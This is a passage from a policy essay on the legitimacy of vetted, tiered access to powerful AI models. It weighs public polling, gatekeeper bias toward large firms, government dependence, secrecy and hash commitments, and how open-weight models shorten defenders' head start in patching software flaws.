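Vetting does little here because the danger comes from authorised use. A genuine officer's search can still return a false match that harms an innocent person. Requiring a warrant for each search would address the public's concern about purpose, and the DNA experiment gives good reason to expect that it would raise acceptance. But a warrant would not make the software more accurate. The bias in the British police algorithm went unpublished for over a year, so a provider should also require published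 error rates for each ethnic group and a record of every search, whether or not these conditions are popular.

### Objections

No access rule should pass merely because it polls well, since public approval doesn't establish normative legitimacy. A majority can approve of something unjust, and most of the AI polls question Americans, while an attack with a misused model can hit people anywhere. Polls are still useful for finding out which conditions people attach to a power, and Beetham thought legitimacy depended on those conditions. Surveys can't show whether a rule meets Raz's test, which is whether people are safer because somebody restricted the model. Records of flaws found and fixed would be some evidence of that.

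**Private gatekeepers favour large incumbents.** Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Some of the first partners also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so Anthropic was deciding on access for its own business partners. Carter and Butchello's interviewees had the same worry about biology, where tests of legitimacy tend to favour established institutions over newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South.

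Giving large firms access first makes sense because a flaw in Windows or iOS exposes far more people than one in a small company's product. That reason weakens as access spreads. Anthropic now offers small testing firms an alternative route that requires a year-old business registration, two certified testers and a sample of recent work, and OpenAI's automatic checks reduce the scope for favouritism. But automatic checks make mistakes that nobody will explain, and human reviewers are more likely to recognise famous names. Publishing approval and refusal rates by size of organisation and by country would show how serious the bias is.

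Americans' confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI depends partly on which party is in office, so a scheme that relies on one government's approval could lose the confidence of one party's supporters after an election. The government could also use the scheme against a company in a dispute. Anthropic currently reviews its top tier with the US government, and the Pentagon has labelled the company a security risk.

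Support for the government's right to set standards is steadier across the parties, so it would help to have rules that outlast an administration, such as published criteria and a right to challenge a refusal in court. Involving several governments would reduce dependence on any one of them, but it would also let more states see who holds dangerous capabilities.

**Secrecy prevents public judgement.** Nobody outside a small group can tell whether the December cryptography findings justified the alarm or the delay. People cannot hold anyone to account for a decision they cannot see, and the contradictory notices gave them little reason to defer to the decision-makers. But publishing the methods would help attackers long before most organisations could replace the affected systems.

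The companies could tell the public much of what it needs to know without helping attackers. They could state how they decide whom to tell, which outside experts have checked the findings, and when they will publish. In April Anthropic adopted a partial solution for flaws that its partners had not yet fixed. It published a cryptographic hash of the details, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly reconstruct the original, and promised to reveal the specifics after a fix. Anyone can then check that the revealed text matches the fingerprint, which proves that Anthropic had it in April and has not altered it since. The same method could prove that the cryptography findings existed by a given date, provided that the models have not weakened the hash function.

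**Open-weight models may make tiered access short-lived.** Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, and nobody vets the people who download them. Anthropic expected abilities like those of Mythos Preview to spread before long. If so, tiered access gives defenders a temporary head start, and its value depends on how they use the time.

Suppose vetted defenders know of 10,000 serious flaws and can fix 500 a month. If an open model with the same skills appears after ten months, half the flaws will remain. Defenders could fix them all with either a 20-month lead or a rate of 1,000 fixes a month. CyberScoop reports that organisations used a weaker, publicly available Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It also cites security groups' warning that attackers may soon exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Faster patching may therefore help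 as much as stricter vetting, and it does not require anyone to decide who deserves trust.

Giving defenders a head start helps less in biology, because a software company can patch a billion phones in days, but nobody can protect people against a new virus that quickly. The decision whether to release a model's weights at all therefore matters more there than the choice of who gets access, and pollsters have hardly asked the public about it.
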